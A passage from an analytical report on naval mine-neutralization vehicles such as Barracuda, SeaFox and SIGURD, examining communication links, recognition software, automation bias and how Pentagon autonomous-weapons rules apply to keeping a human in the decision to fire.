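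Even so, the Swedish forces moved the vehicle to a safe place and destroyed it, which was sensible because they would have had trouble confirming from the outside that a disarming mechanism had worked after so long in salt water. The case suggests that a SeaFox with a broken cable disarms and ends up on the bottom, but it involves only one vehicle and is not evidence of how Archerfish or the K-Ster behaves.

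The lost SeaFox caused political trouble years later. OE Digital's *Gazprom* reported that in October 2022, two weeks after explosions wrecked the Nord Stream pipelines, a spokesman for the Russian gas company Gazprom said on state television that the device found in 2015 had belonged to NATO. Sweden was not a member of NATO in 2015 or 2022. A 1.5-kilogram warhead could not have caused the explosions, which the Danish and Swedish authorities compared to several hundred kilograms of explosive.

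A crew can lose live warheads even when no cable breaks. During the 2015 trial on USS Independence, an inert Archerfish failed to leave its launcher when the crew gave the command. According to DOT&E, if the vehicles had been live, the crew would have had to jettison the whole launcher, which could have put up to four warheads on the seabed.

At a 65% success rate, a crew destroying 20 contacts would have about 11 failed vehicles. Some might never leave the launcher, and some might fail close enough for the crew to find them easily. In the worst case, though, all 11 would be left behind armed. The crew should record each one's last tracked position, but a vehicle can drift after its cable breaks, so a later crew would have to search for it with sonar much as it would for a mine.

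## Barracuda: asking for permission to fire without a cable

The U.S. Navy is developing Barracuda, an expendable neutralizer with no cable back to the boat that launches it, so a rough seabed can't end a run the way it ended so many Archerfish runs. But the fibre on an Archerfish or a SeaFox also carries live video, and a Barracuda operator has to decide whether to fire from whatever pictures arrive without it. Raytheon, part of the American arms company RTX, makes the vehicle and is the source of most public information about it.

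### From launch to explosion

Barracuda weighs 26 pounds (about 12 kilograms), according to Seapower, little more than a quarter as much as a SeaFox. It has the same diameter as a standard sonobuoy, a listening device that aircraft drop into the sea, so aircraft could one day launch it with equipment they already carry. The Navy plans to launch it first from an uncrewed diesel boat, which enters the mined area while its controllers stay outside, on a littoral combat ship, another vessel or the shore. By July 2025 the Navy had received nine of the 48 boats it wants, according to its *Mine Countermeasures Unmanned Surface Vehicle (MCM USV)*.

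A towed sonar, the AN/AQS-20C, searches first, and its software picks out mine-like contacts. A Barracuda then leaves its launcher and travels to one contact, driven by four small water jets. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a buoy at the surface relays messages. According to RTX, the buoy reports to the host platform by radio and sends navigation data to the vehicle by underwater sound.

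The vehicle searches for the object near the recorded position using a sonar in its nose, without anyone steering it. At contact 27, software would have to choose between the two echoes.

Andy Wilde, a Raytheon business development director, described the last part of the run in The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Needs to Kill the 'Weapons That Wait'* (2020). The vehicle hovers two to three feet from the object while its camera records an image. The boat relays the image to an operator, who has to confirm that the object is a mine before the charge explodes.

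Published accounts differ on whether a cable connects the vehicle to its buoy. RTX calls Barracuda untethered, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Raytheon to build unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) with explosive warhead* (2023) describes wireless operation from the boat, but Seapower reports that a tether joins the vehicle to the buoy. All three could be right if "untethered" means only that no cable runs back to the boat. A thin wire to the buoy could carry live video, but it could also snag and break. Sound can carry much less data than a wire. RTX explains how navigation data reaches the vehicle but not how the picture reaches the surface.

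### A few pictures instead of live video

A SeaFox operator steers the vehicle and watches the picture change. If weed hides the fittings, the operator can move the vehicle along the object or around to its other side. By the time the operator fires, the camera has probably shown the object from several angles that the operator chose.

If Barracuda's pictures travel by sound, the operator gets only a few, and software chooses the view. Underwater acoustic modems typically carry between a few hundred and some tens of thousands of bits per second, and the rate falls with distance and noise. RTX gives no figure for Barracuda. At 10,000 bits per second, a compressed still picture of 50 kilobytes would take 40 seconds to arrive:

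50,000 bytes × 8 bits per byte / 10,000 bits per second = 40 seconds

Even modest live video needs several hundred thousand bits per second.

Halving the picture's detail in each direction would cut the data to roughly a quarter and the wait to about ten seconds. But according to Taylor and Cordes' curve, this could lower the chance of a correct identification from about 92% to 77%. Their experiment used still pictures, so it resembles a Barracuda operator's task more closely than a SeaFox operator's.

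Hovering so close helps in cloudy water but narrows the view. From three feet away, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about three and a half feet wide. A picture of contact 27, a six-foot cylinder, would show little more than half of it, and the lifting lugs and bolted plate might be in the part left out. The operator would need a second picture from further along the cylinder, which would take another 40 seconds, if the system allows the request.

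The operator also depends on the software to find the object. If the vehicle's sonar misses a mine, or the software rejects it as a rock, the operator may never receive a picture of it. Human approval can stop a charge from exploding beside a harmless object or a pipeline, but it does little to prevent the more dangerous mistake of passing over a mine. A crew could reduce that risk by asking for a picture of whatever the vehicle finds at each recorded position, whether or not it looks like a mine.

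### When the answer comes late or not at all

Over an acoustic link, which is slower than a SeaFox's fibre, the picture is already old when the operator answers. If it takes 40 seconds to arrive and the operator studies it for another 20, a diver has had a minute to swim up to the mine unseen. The travel time of the sound itself hardly matters, since it crosses a kilometre of seawater in about two thirds of a second.

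The vehicle also has to hold its position. In a one-knot current, it would otherwise drift about 30 metres in that minute, far enough at contact 27 to reach the other echo. The charge would then explode beside the rock, although the operator had approved destroying the mine. Designers can prevent this by having the system cancel the approval whenever the vehicle's sonar loses the object, so that the operator has to see a new picture.

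RTX advertises that the vehicle's autonomy increases "operator bandwidth", which presumably means that one person can handle more vehicles. If four vehicles reach their objects in the same minute, the operator has to study three pictures before getting to the fourth. The queue and the vehicles' draining batteries give the operator a reason to answer quickly.

A message may have to cross three links instead of a single fibre: between the ship and the boat, the boat and the buoy, and the buoy and the vehicle. If each link works 95% of the time and the links fail independently, all three work at once only about 86% of the time.

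If the link fails before the operator's approval arrives, the mine survives, as it does when a fibre breaks. A failure just after approval could be more dangerous. According to Seapower, the vehicle moves in to the mine after the operator confirms it. If the vehicle needs no further command, a link failure during that approach would leave the operator unable to withdraw approval if a fishing boat appeared. On a SeaFox, a fibre break at that point would prevent the explosion.

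An enemy can cause these failures deliberately. The Navy's fact file describes line-of-sight radio links to the uncrewed boat, which a transmitter on a nearby coast might jam. Noise from ships could also interfere with the sound link by accident. As long as the vehicle cannot fire without approval, jamming keeps it from destroying the mine and delays the clearance.

An unreliable link may lead to worse decisions than a dead one, because an operator with one poor picture and little chance of getting another may approve the shot to avoid wasting the vehicle.

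### The demonstration Captain George described

In January 2020 Captain Danielle George, who managed the Navy's mine warfare programmes, told a naval symposium in Arlington, Virginia, about a demonstration of this kind of exchange. An uncrewed boat towed the sonar in place of the Navy's intended boat, which was still in testing. An algorithm recognized a target, and the system sent the operator a snapshot with the question, as George put it, "do you want me to blow this up?"

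The Navy wanted to show that it could find and destroy a mine in one outing, without handing the contact to another unit. Its budget justification, *Surface & Shallow Water MCM* (2018), lists "reducing or eliminating" the time that analysts spend after a mission on detecting, classifying, identifying and deciding. In Defense Media Network's *Raytheon Barracuda Concept Rapidly Identifies and Neutralizes Mines at Sea*, Randy Brandenburg of Raytheon, the system's vendor, predicted that work which had taken weeks or months would soon take days or hours. But in 2025 the Navy's fact file still described operators studying three-dimensional images of bottom mines after the mission.

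George's published remarks do not include the number of targets, the algorithm's error rate or the operator's answer. It is also unclear what the snapshot showed. The National Interest lists Barracuda as part of the demonstration, but George (2020), in *U.S. Navy Mine Warfare Programs*, slides dated 16 January, reported that the detailed design of the vehicle was only beginning. Any Barracuda in the demonstration was therefore an early prototype or a substitute, and the snapshot may have come from the towed sonar. If it did, the operator was deciding from evidence that normally shows only that an object is mine-like. The demonstration is good evidence that the Navy could send the question to an operator, but it provides little evidence of how sound the operator's answer was.

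George said Barracuda "can be used autonomously, but that is not what we plan to do", and that the current plan was to have an operator in the loop. According to The National Interest, George and Wilde said that the technology for complete autonomy existed but that doctrine required a person to decide whether to explode a mine. Barracuda did not yet have a detailed design, so their claim about the technology was a prediction of what the vehicle would be able to do.

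The Navy could change its plan, subject to the rules on autonomous weapons. Seapower's later article says an operator confirms the mine "for now". In July 2025, Raytheon still said a person makes the final decision.

### From the contract to Narragansett Bay

The Navy awarded Raytheon the development contract in April 2018. It was worth $83.3 million, with options that could raise it to $362.7 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. HigherGov, a company that compiles US government contract records, lists only one bid.

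Barracuda is meant first to destroy the near-surface mines that Archerfish can't attack, and George's slides list no other mission. HigherGov's *Surface and Shallow Water Mine Countermeasures*, a summary of the Navy's budget request for fiscal 2026, says later improvements may extend it to mines in mid-water and on the seabed. RTX, the manufacturer, already advertises it as capable against all three, but its advertising is so far the only support for that claim.

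Raytheon completed the critical design review, the main check on a design before testing, in July 2023, according to Seapower. Defence Blog's *Raytheon tests new sea-mine neutralizer* gives the date as March. The company had meanwhile begun building 128 development vehicles, 63 for its own trials and 65 for the Navy's. In spring 2025, it said the Navy's share was 85, according to Seapower's *Sea-Air-Space*.

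Raytheon first tested the vehicle in April 2024, in a tank with artificial waves and currents at a Navy laboratory in Maryland. According to Defense Daily's *RTX Barracuda Mine Neutralizer Completed Test Series* (2024), the company said the vehicle had detected and tracked a target and held its position by itself. Holding position is essential if the vehicle has to wait for an answer before firing, but Raytheon published no figures for how strong the currents were or how far the vehicle strayed.

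Raytheon then moved its tests to Narragansett Bay, near its factory in Rhode Island. In April 2025 Bill Guarini, a Raytheon director, said the vehicle was still running with a tether, which only collected data and carried no commands (Fabey, *Navy League 2025*, 2025). Shephard's *Raytheon’s Barracuda completes anti-mine tests as company looks to expand role* (2025) reported the same week that untethered tests had already taken place. That was probably a misunderstanding, because the company announced the first untethered run three months later.

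In that announcement, on 8 July, RTX (2025) said that Barracuda had navigated, communicated, and detected and identified targets on its own in open water. RTX did not say how many targets there were, how many mistakes the vehicle made, what the water conditions were or how long a picture took to reach an operator, and it did not mention a live warhead. If the company's account is accurate, the test shows that the vehicle can run without a cable, but not how often it finds the right object.

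The Navy has said less. In May 2025 its Panama City laboratory took part in Integrated Battle Problem 25.5, a week-long exercise in clearing a path through a simulated minefield. *Navy lab's mine warfare technologies put to the test at IBP 25.5* (Roman, 2025) describes Barracuda's part as a briefing display, which engineers had made more hands-on after feedback from the previous year. Sailors could examine the system and give their opinions, but the article does not describe a run in the water.

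### When production might start

The expected date of first production has slipped. Seapower gave fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). Later statements, including a Navy contract forecast reproduced in HigherGov's *Barracuda Mine Neutralization* (2025), suggest a date after that. The latest budget document is *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense.

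| Statement | Source | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Guarini, spring 2025 | Seapower | First production in 2027 |
| Guarini, April 2025 | Fabey | Initial operational capability in 2027 |
| Company announcement, July 2025 | RTX | First production and initial capability by 2030 |
| Navy forecast, December 2025 | HigherGov | Production contract in the first quarter of 2028 |
| Budget request, April 2026 | Department of War | No date |

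The Navy's forecast is the best guide because the Navy is the buyer and its forecast is more specific than "by 2030". It estimates that the contract will be worth $100 million to $250 million and awarded without competition. HigherGov does not specify whether the quarter is fiscal or calendar, but either way it begins after fiscal 2027 ends.

The April 2026 budget request includes $32.5 million for Barracuda and the uncrewed boat together in fiscal 2027, almost the same as the year before. The document lists research spending, so its lack of a production date is not a sign of further delay.

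In spring 2025 Raytheon expected the Navy to begin development tests in 2026 and run operational tests in 2027, the same year as first production. If the tests keep to that schedule and production does not start until 2028, the Navy will know how the vehicle performs before it buys many, which it did not manage with Archerfish. Neither the Navy nor Raytheon appears to have published results from the Navy's own tests.

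Raytheon is already working on underwater launches. *Raytheon and CET unveil Hadalus UUV* (Naval Today, August 2026) reported that Hadalus, a 10.4-metre uncrewed submarine with a range of more than 3,700 kilometres, had demonstrated a submerged launch during a Navy exercise. The article does not name Barracuda as the payload, but it describes the prospect of a single craft that could detect, reacquire and engage a target in one mission. Raytheon promotes such a craft as much harder to detect than a surface vessel. Sending a picture to a distant operator would probably require a radio transmission at the surface, which could reveal that something was there.

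## Proposals to automate identification and destruction

Software performs nearly every step before a Barracuda operator decides whether to detonate the charge. At least one company now offers to automate that decision too.

On 3 December 2026 the Royal Navy showed reporters at Portland what it calls its first autonomous system for destroying mines, Project Mako. *Project Mako mine killer offers rapid deployment option* (Willett, 2026) describes an uncrewed 11-metre boat that follows a planned route to the search area and lowers a tethered vehicle into the water. Up to four people in a control room watch the live camera and sonar pictures, steer the vehicle with hand-held controllers, and fire the charge once the vehicle has withdrawn. Although the Navy calls the system autonomous, a person still decides to fire, as on the PAP 104 in the 1970s. The Navy spent six months and £5 million on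 the system and says it is ready to deploy.

The American company Vatn Systems launched SIGURD, an autonomous mine countermeasure system, in July 2026. The armed version steers itself into "confirmed targets". Operators can keep a human in the loop or choose "a fully autonomous engagement mode", according to Marine Technology News' *Vatn Systems Launches Autonomous Mine Countermeasure System* (2026).

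### Five degrees of automation

There are several ways to divide the work between those two arrangements. Each row of this table gives the machine more of it.

| What the machine does | What a person still does | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Travels to the recorded position | Finds and identifies the object, authorizes, fires | In service on SeaFox and Archerfish |
| Also homes in on the object and hovers beside it | Identifies, authorizes, fires | K-Ster hovers automatically; Barracuda has done both in company tests |
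| Also identifies the object | Confirms the identification and authorizes | Barracuda, in development |
| Fires unless a person objects | Stops a wrong shot | No navy or manufacturer appears to have proposed it for mines |
| Fires at anything it identifies as a mine inside an approved area | Approves the area | Possibly SIGURD, as a prototype |

Automating the vehicle's travel is the least controversial step. Kongsberg lists automatic navigation among the Minesniper's features. Automating homing and hovering saves the operator more work, but it also means that software determines which side of the object the operator sees.

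Some systems promoted as autonomous still rely on people to identify mines. In November 2026 the American shipbuilder HII and the French company Thales announced an "end-to-end autonomous" demonstration. Their press release, Seapower's *HII and Thales Successfully Demonstrate Expeditionary PathMaster's Autonomous End-to-End MCM* (2026), describes recognition software that helps operators classify sonar contacts and a remotely operated vehicle that then provides images for visual identification. Norway's Eelume S comes closer to identifying mines by itself. Army Recognition's *Norway's Eelume S replaces traditional mine hunting vessels* describes a single vehicle that detects, classifies and identifies objects with its own sonar and camera, and can travel up to 64 kilometres. Barracuda also classified targets itself in its July 2025 test, but a person had the final decision, according to Army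 Recognition's *U.S. Navy mine counter-measure efforts advance with Raytheon Barracuda underwater neutralization vehicle*.

Letting a vehicle fire unless a person objects would work badly over a slow underwater link. If the vehicle sent a picture as it began a one-minute countdown, and the picture took 40 seconds to arrive, the operator would have 20 seconds to recognize a mistake and get an objection back to the vehicle. If the link failed, the operator could not stop the vehicle from firing.

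How much of the decision SIGURD automates depends on who confirms the "confirmed targets", which Vatn has not explained. If a person has already looked at a picture of each object, the autonomous mode carries out a decision someone made earlier, much as a helicopter crew works through a commander's list. If the vehicle's own software confirms the targets, nobody looks at the pictures. According to Defense Daily's *Vatn Rapidly Develops Autonomous UUV For Mine Countermeasures*, the company says SIGURD has detected and intercepted inert mines and went from concept to first interception in eight weeks. Vatn has not said how many attempts it made or how many missed.

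Norway may also be moving toward a system that belongs in the bottom row of the table. Kongsberg's *Maritime Mine Counter Measures* describes a "fully autonomous" national system in which uncrewed boats carry disposal vehicles into the minefield and launch them. As Project Mako shows, that description could also fit a system in which a person fires every charge.

### What removing the operator would save

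Andy Wilde of Raytheon says in Osborn's *U.S. Navy continues to fast-track a "take the man out…"*, "We do not have the luxury of spending months clearing mines." The US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that looks for commercial technology, recently held a prize challenge for faster and cheaper ways to clear mines with crews farther from danger. In *Breaching the Barriers* (2026), a sponsored article, Defender manufacturer VideoRay describes one entry, a device that lets an uncrewed boat launch and recover a Defender beyond the horizon.

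That device saves time and keeps people away from the mines while leaving the decision to fire unchanged. Most of the time in minehunting is spent travelling, searching and positioning, so a navy can automate much of the work and still have an operator make that decision. In the earlier example, 100 inspections took 17 to 20 hours. If it took another minute per object to send a picture and have a person judge it, the total would rise by an hour and forty minutes. If software passed on only the dozen or so objects it identified as mines, this review would add about 12 minutes, but nobody would check the objects the software had rejected.

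Lost links make a better case for automation, because a vehicle that can fire without a link could destroy a mine even while an enemy jams the radio. A person could still approve each target if a reusable vehicle first photographed the object and brought the pictures back. The armed vehicle would then fire without a link only if what it found matched the approved pictures. This needs two trips, and the software would still have to recognize the object, but it would have to match one known object instead of telling mines from everything else on the seabed. It couldn't detect every change since the first visit, such as a diver just outside the camera's view.

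Human authorization becomes a bottleneck when one operator supervises many vehicles. Vatn Systems claims in *Skelmir S6*, a page about the vehicle on which it builds SIGURD, that one user can plan and monitor hundreds of units. If 200 vehicles each reached a new object every ten minutes and sent a picture of it, the operator would receive 20 pictures a minute and have three seconds for each. An operator who wanted 20 seconds per picture could keep up with 30 vehicles at most, and only if the pictures arrived at even intervals. A navy that wants swarms on this scale has to hire more operators, let software discard most of the pictures, or let the vehicles destroy objects without asking an operator.

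### The 2016 simulation and its inputs

*Efficacy Evaluation of Current and Future Naval Mine Warfare Neutralization Method*, the Naval Postgraduate School project, estimates the value of using several craft in parallel. Kady and colleagues simulated a square minefield ten nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) on each side, containing 100 mines and 400 other echoes, a minority of them mine-like. In each run, one, two or four craft cleared the field, all using the same type of neutralizer. The team ran the model 3,645 times, once for every combination of number of craft, type of neutralizer, and low, medium or high values of five inputs such as speed and failure rate.

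| Neutralizer and craft | Hours with one craft | Hours with two | Hours with four | Mines destroyed per weapon, one craft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLQ-48, minehunting ship | 98 | 53 | 31 | 0.67 |
| SeaFox, minehunting ship | 89 | 48 | 28 | 0.77 |
| SeaFox, helicopter | 79 | 42 | 25 | 0.78 |
| Archerfish, helicopter | 66 | 35 | 21 | 0.92 |
| Barracuda, helicopter | 53 | 28 | 16 | 0.96 |

Four craft finished in a little under a third of the time that one needed. Each was a ship or helicopter with its own crew, so the model did not test whether one operator could run many vehicles. Kady and colleagues expected human interaction and the number of control links to limit the gain from adding more craft. Their result supports buying more crewed helicopters at least as well as it supports removing the crews.

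Barracuda ranked first because the team assumed that it would be the fastest neutralizer, take the least time to launch and fail least often. It existed only as a plan in 2016, and the team's inputs for all the systems were notional.

Two of those inputs also have confusing labels. One is called "Radar_ID_Accuracy", which the report defines as the chance of correctly recognizing mine-like clutter. Its value is 0.15 for Barracuda and 0.30 for the SLQ-48. The same quantity seems to become the "Probability of Misidentification" in the analysis. The second meaning must be correct, because otherwise Barracuda, the newest system, would be wrong about clutter 85% of the time and do worse than the SLQ-48, the oldest.

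"Weapon_Success" has the same trouble. Its value for Barracuda is 0.05, and a weapon that worked 5% of the time would need about 20 shots per mine. The results show barely more than one. They fit if 5% is the failure rate and a second shot always works after a failed one:

1 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95

With the 10% that the team assumed for Archerfish, the same calculation gives 0.91, again close to the table's value. In the Navy's tests, 35% of Archerfish vehicles failed before the operator could attack. Using 35% instead lowers the result to 0.74, which would place Archerfish behind SeaFox.

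Of the inputs that the team compared, misidentification had the largest effect on the time needed, which is a reason to improve recognition, whether by people or software. But the model only accounted for clutter being mistaken for a mine, never the reverse. The program also left out water clarity, although the team had listed visibility among its conditions. The model therefore doesn't help in deciding whether software could safely take over from the person at the screen.

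### What recognition software can do so far

Navies already use software to pick out mine-like contacts in sonar surveys. The British company SeeByte has supplied such software to the American, British, Dutch, Belgian, Australian and New Zealand navies. SeeByte's *ATR System* describes it as "an assist tool" for analysts who review the data after a mission. This software classifies contacts from a distance, whereas a machine that replaced the operator of a disposal vehicle would have to identify the object close up. Researchers have published much less about close-up identification.

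Even the survey work relies on small datasets. In *Mine-JEPA*, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2026) used 1,170 public images from side-scan sonar, which images the seabed on either side of a moving vehicle. People had marked 668 objects in the images, 437 of them as mine-like. The team cut the images into about 153,000 small squares and first trained a neural network on unlabelled squares to learn the general look of the seabed. They then trained it on 706 labelled squares to separate mine-like contacts from everything else.

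On 86 test squares, the network found about 91% of the mine-like contacts. Another network, trained on 1.7 billion ordinary pictures, found 88%. If about half of the squares showed mine-like contacts, the two networks differed by about one contact. Finding 39 of 43 contacts would give a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 96% for the true detection rate.

Several features of the test probably inflated the software's scores. Its unlabelled training squares came from all 1,170 images, including those in the test, so the test seabed was not new to it. Many of the squares it had to reject showed empty seabed, which is easy to tell from a mine. When Kwon and colleagues had it separate mine-like contacts, other objects and plain seabed, it did worst on the other objects, scoring 0.73 on a scale that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Those objects are the rocks and debris that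 make real minehunting difficult. People had labelled the targets only as mine-like, so even if the software had scored perfectly, someone would still have had to identify them.

A 91% recognition rate would be poor at the last step. Software on a disposal vehicle with that rate would have a 61% chance of leaving at least one mine in a field of ten, compared with 10% for an operator who recognized 99%.

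For camera pictures the evidence is thinner still:

- Yan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underwater object detection for smooth and autonomous operations of naval missions*, collected 243 underwater images in bright, low and almost no light, and tried three recognition programs on them.
- *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models* (2025) tested a popular family of detectors on 10,000 images of four kinds of marine object. The researchers added low contrast, motion blur, noise and green or blue tints by computer.
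- A US defence research project plans to publish more than 150,000 images of underwater munitions, together with over 150 three-dimensional models. According to SERDP-ESTCP, the programme that funds it, the aim is to find out how good optical data has to be, given the light, the visibility and the noise in the camera.

The last of these comes closest to what a navy needs to know. Computer-generated blur is convenient because researchers can set the exact amount, but it may not look like silt lit by a vehicle's own lamp in front of the lens. No published study appears to give an error rate for software that identifies sea mines in live close-range video.

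Willett's *NATO's CMRE develops AI-enhanced capability for detecting drifting mines* describes sea trials by NATO's research centre in which aerial drones with two kinds of sensor looked for drifting mines, and software helped to identify and track them. This problem is easier because a drone views a floating mine mostly through air, so success would be little evidence that software could identify a bottom mine in one-foot visibility.

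### The Knifefish test off Boston

Knifefish is an untethered US Navy underwater vehicle that hunts for mines with sonar. After the crew recovers it, machine-learning software analyses its recordings. In May 2019, Navy operators ran 12 missions with it near the entrance to Boston harbour, six in each of two areas where the Navy had placed imitation foreign mines, some moored and some on the bottom.

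In *Knifefish UUV*, part of its fiscal 2019 report, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) found the testing adequate for its limited purpose but declined to predict how the vehicle would perform elsewhere. The test areas resembled the waters in which the developers had trained and tuned the software, and the imitation mines were of a few types that the developers had also used. The test produced no data on whether Knifefish could tell a mine from a harmless object that looked like one.

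Software can do well in such a test without having learned to recognize mines. Suppose every training picture with a mine showed smooth sand, and most pictures without one showed gravel. The software could learn to tell sand from gravel instead. It would score well off Boston, but in the Gulf it would classify every object on sand as a mine, or miss a mine on gravel. A person who knows what a lifting lug looks like can also make mistakes in new water, but is less likely to make this one.

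Recognition software has changed enormously in the seven years since this result, but the flaw in the test design would leave the same doubt about a 2026 network tested only on the seabed it was trained on.

*Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) compares 14 neural networks of different sizes on high-resolution sonar images from three places. The researchers trained each network on images from two of the places and tested it on the third, then rotated. They compared sizes partly because earlier researchers had kept networks small for fear that a large one would memorize the few training images available. Larger networks often did much better on the unfamiliar seabed and never did worse.

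These results are encouraging for automation, but for one of the scores, Moore and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best result. A recognition program gives each object a number and counts the object as a target if that number is above the threshold. A crew arriving in a new strait has to set the threshold before anyone knows which of the objects there are mines. The results also come from only three places, which is very few when one of them might be unusually easy.

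### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Having a person approve the machine's choice protects against these problems only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. Experiments in other fields suggest that people often miss such errors.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave volunteers a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they did worse at monitoring than volunteers without an aid. They also followed the aid's wrong recommendations when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

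A more recent experiment is closer to the task of an operator examining a still picture. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays, a kind of image they read every working day. Each X-ray had a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists graded correctly 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

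Neither experiment involved mines, and there seems to be no published experiment that did. The radiologists also had to choose among several grades, which leaves more room for a suggestion to mislead them than a choice between "mine" and "rock" does. Even so, an operator asked "do you want me to blow this up?", the question Captain George described in 2020, would already know that the machine had identified the object as a mine.

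An operator would also get little practice at catching errors. If software recognized all ten mines among 100 contacts and mistook two of the 90 harmless objects for mines, the operator would receive 12 requests to authorize destruction. Someone who approved all 12 without looking would be right ten times. The two mistakes might go unnoticed, because the explosion could break up the rock or pipe that would have revealed them.

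A navy could make the operator's check more effective by hiding the software's classification until the operator had judged the picture. It could also insert pictures of known rocks among the real ones, each with a false request to fire, and count how many the operator approved. Neither measure needs new technology or a trip to sea. Both take time, especially the second, and neither would help if the operator had only three seconds per picture.

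### The argument that mines are only objects

People who would hesitate to let a machine choose human targets may be more willing to let it choose mines, because mines are unoccupied objects and destroying them usually makes the sea safer. If the software makes a mistake, it will likely destroy a rock, and most mistaken shots would probably be as harmless. This is the best reason to think that mine neutralizers could work without human operators sooner than other weapons.

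In a few cases, destroying an object automatically could cause serious harm. A diver may be working beside it, or a cable, gas pipe or wreck may lie behind it. Even a small shaped charge could kill the diver or cut the cable. A long, smooth cylinder on the seabed may be a survey vehicle, and a much larger one may be a stationary submarine.

A navy could program the vehicle never to fire within 500 metres of a charted pipeline, and could set a similar rule for known wrecks. Software would probably follow such rules more reliably than a tired operator. But charts don't show divers, submarines, or an object that a trawler recently dragged towards a pipeline. The vehicle would need to recognize things its designers had not thought of, or at least stop when it detected something unfamiliar.

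A vehicle could identify an object correctly and still be wrong to destroy it. If ordered to destroy any explosive device in its area, a vehicle would have correctly identified the lost SeaFox that lay near the Nord Stream pipeline in 2015 as explosive, and would have set off its own charge beside the pipe. The 42 mines in the Fehmarn Belt were also real, but there was disagreement about when to detonate them and how the explosions would affect porpoises.

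An enemy could exploit a vehicle that fires at anything resembling a mine. A fibreglass dummy costs little, and each one could use up a neutralizer. An enemy might even lay a dummy against an uncharted cable so that the clearance force cuts the cable. A dummy could also fool an operator, but an operator who had already destroyed three hollow ones might become suspicious at the fourth and call the commander, whereas software would alert the commander only if somebody had foreseen the trick.

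The argument also leaves out the more dangerous error. The fact that a mine is an object does not protect a tanker crew if software misclassifies it as a rock. Vianello and Giorguli, two retired Italian sailors, one of them an admiral, add in *Why Modern Navies Still Need a Mine Countermeasures Force* that removing mines is not enough to reopen a strait, because shipowners and insurers have to believe that the mines are gone. They call for "an adequate level of assurance". A single explosion in a lane that software had classified as clear could keep ships away for weeks, even if the software had missed fewer mines than people would have.

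Gosselin-Malo (2025) reported in *European navies test new drone tech for undersea operations* that removing mines still required human intervention in some cases when European navies tested new uncrewed systems that year.

### The comparison with influence sweeping

Long before anyone proposed automating a neutralizer, influence sweeps were exploding mines that nobody had looked at or individually approved. The Royal Navy has now received what its programme director calls its "first fully autonomous minesweeping system", according to the UK Ministry of Defence. It seems odd to insist that a person look at each mine before an underwater vehicle destroys it if an empty boat is allowed to set off any mine in a channel.

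Influence sweeps and neutralizers differ in what they can destroy by mistake. An influence sweep carries no warhead. It sends out a signal that can set off only an object with a working trigger and its own explosive, so rocks, cables and divers' air tanks are unaffected. In effect, the mine's firing mechanism serves as the means of identification, with almost no false alarms. An old torpedo or depth charge with a live influence trigger might also go off, but few would consider that a mistake. A neutralizer carries its own explosive and can destroy whatever it stops beside, so its safety depends on a judgment about what the object is, which sweeping does not require.

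The reply doesn't cover mechanical sweeping. A cutter on a towed wire will cut the mooring of a navigation buoy as readily as that of a mine, but this usually just sets the buoy adrift, and someone can retrieve it.

When sweeping mines, navies accept explosions without individual approval, provided that a commander has chosen the area and kept ships and divers out of it. This practice supports approving an area in advance when the force knows what lies there, but it is not evidence of how well software can identify an object, because sweeping requires no identification. Sweeping also cannot selectively avoid detonating a live mine that rests against a gas pipe, which is one reason to send a vehicle with a camera instead.

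## How rules on autonomous weapons apply to mine neutralizers

Captain George and Andy Wilde of Raytheon said in 2020 that doctrine required a person to decide whether to explode a mine. The Pentagon's general policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has no such requirement, but under it most weapons that choose their own targets must pass two reviews by senior officials. A Barracuda that fired by itself would probably need both. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva set a 2028 deadline for working out an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

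### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of its policy, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software can still find and track possible targets, choose when to fire and steer the weapon to the target.

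Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with having a human in the loop, and counts weapons with a human on the loop as autonomous. The match is inexact because a weapon is still semi-autonomous if an operator selects a group of targets and the weapon then engages them one after another without separate approval for each one.

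Designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats at the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. An officer clearing mines might meet the standard by studying a picture of each one, or by choosing an empty stretch of seabed and letting the vehicles clear the mines there.

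NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and its review process for autonomous weapons would serve no purpose if it did. The official may have been describing practice, since there are no known reports, according to Just Security, that the US military has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

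The rules require a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask the operator again. This directly affects a vehicle that has to wait for an answer. If a Barracuda lost sight of contact 27 after receiving approval, it would have to stop the attack or send the operator a new picture.

### The exclusions for mines and wire-guided weapons

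The first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) did not apply to mines, unexploded ordnance, or munitions that an operator guides manually, "e.g., laser- or wire-guided munitions". The 2023 version keeps these exclusions in nearly the same words and adds one for systems that are not weapon systems.

The exclusion for mines does not cover the vehicles built to destroy them, because it lists kinds of equipment, and a SeaFox or a Barracuda is not a mine. Excluding mines makes sense because an influence mine, once armed, attacks a passing ship without anyone's intervention, and so would otherwise fit the definition of an autonomous weapon quite well.

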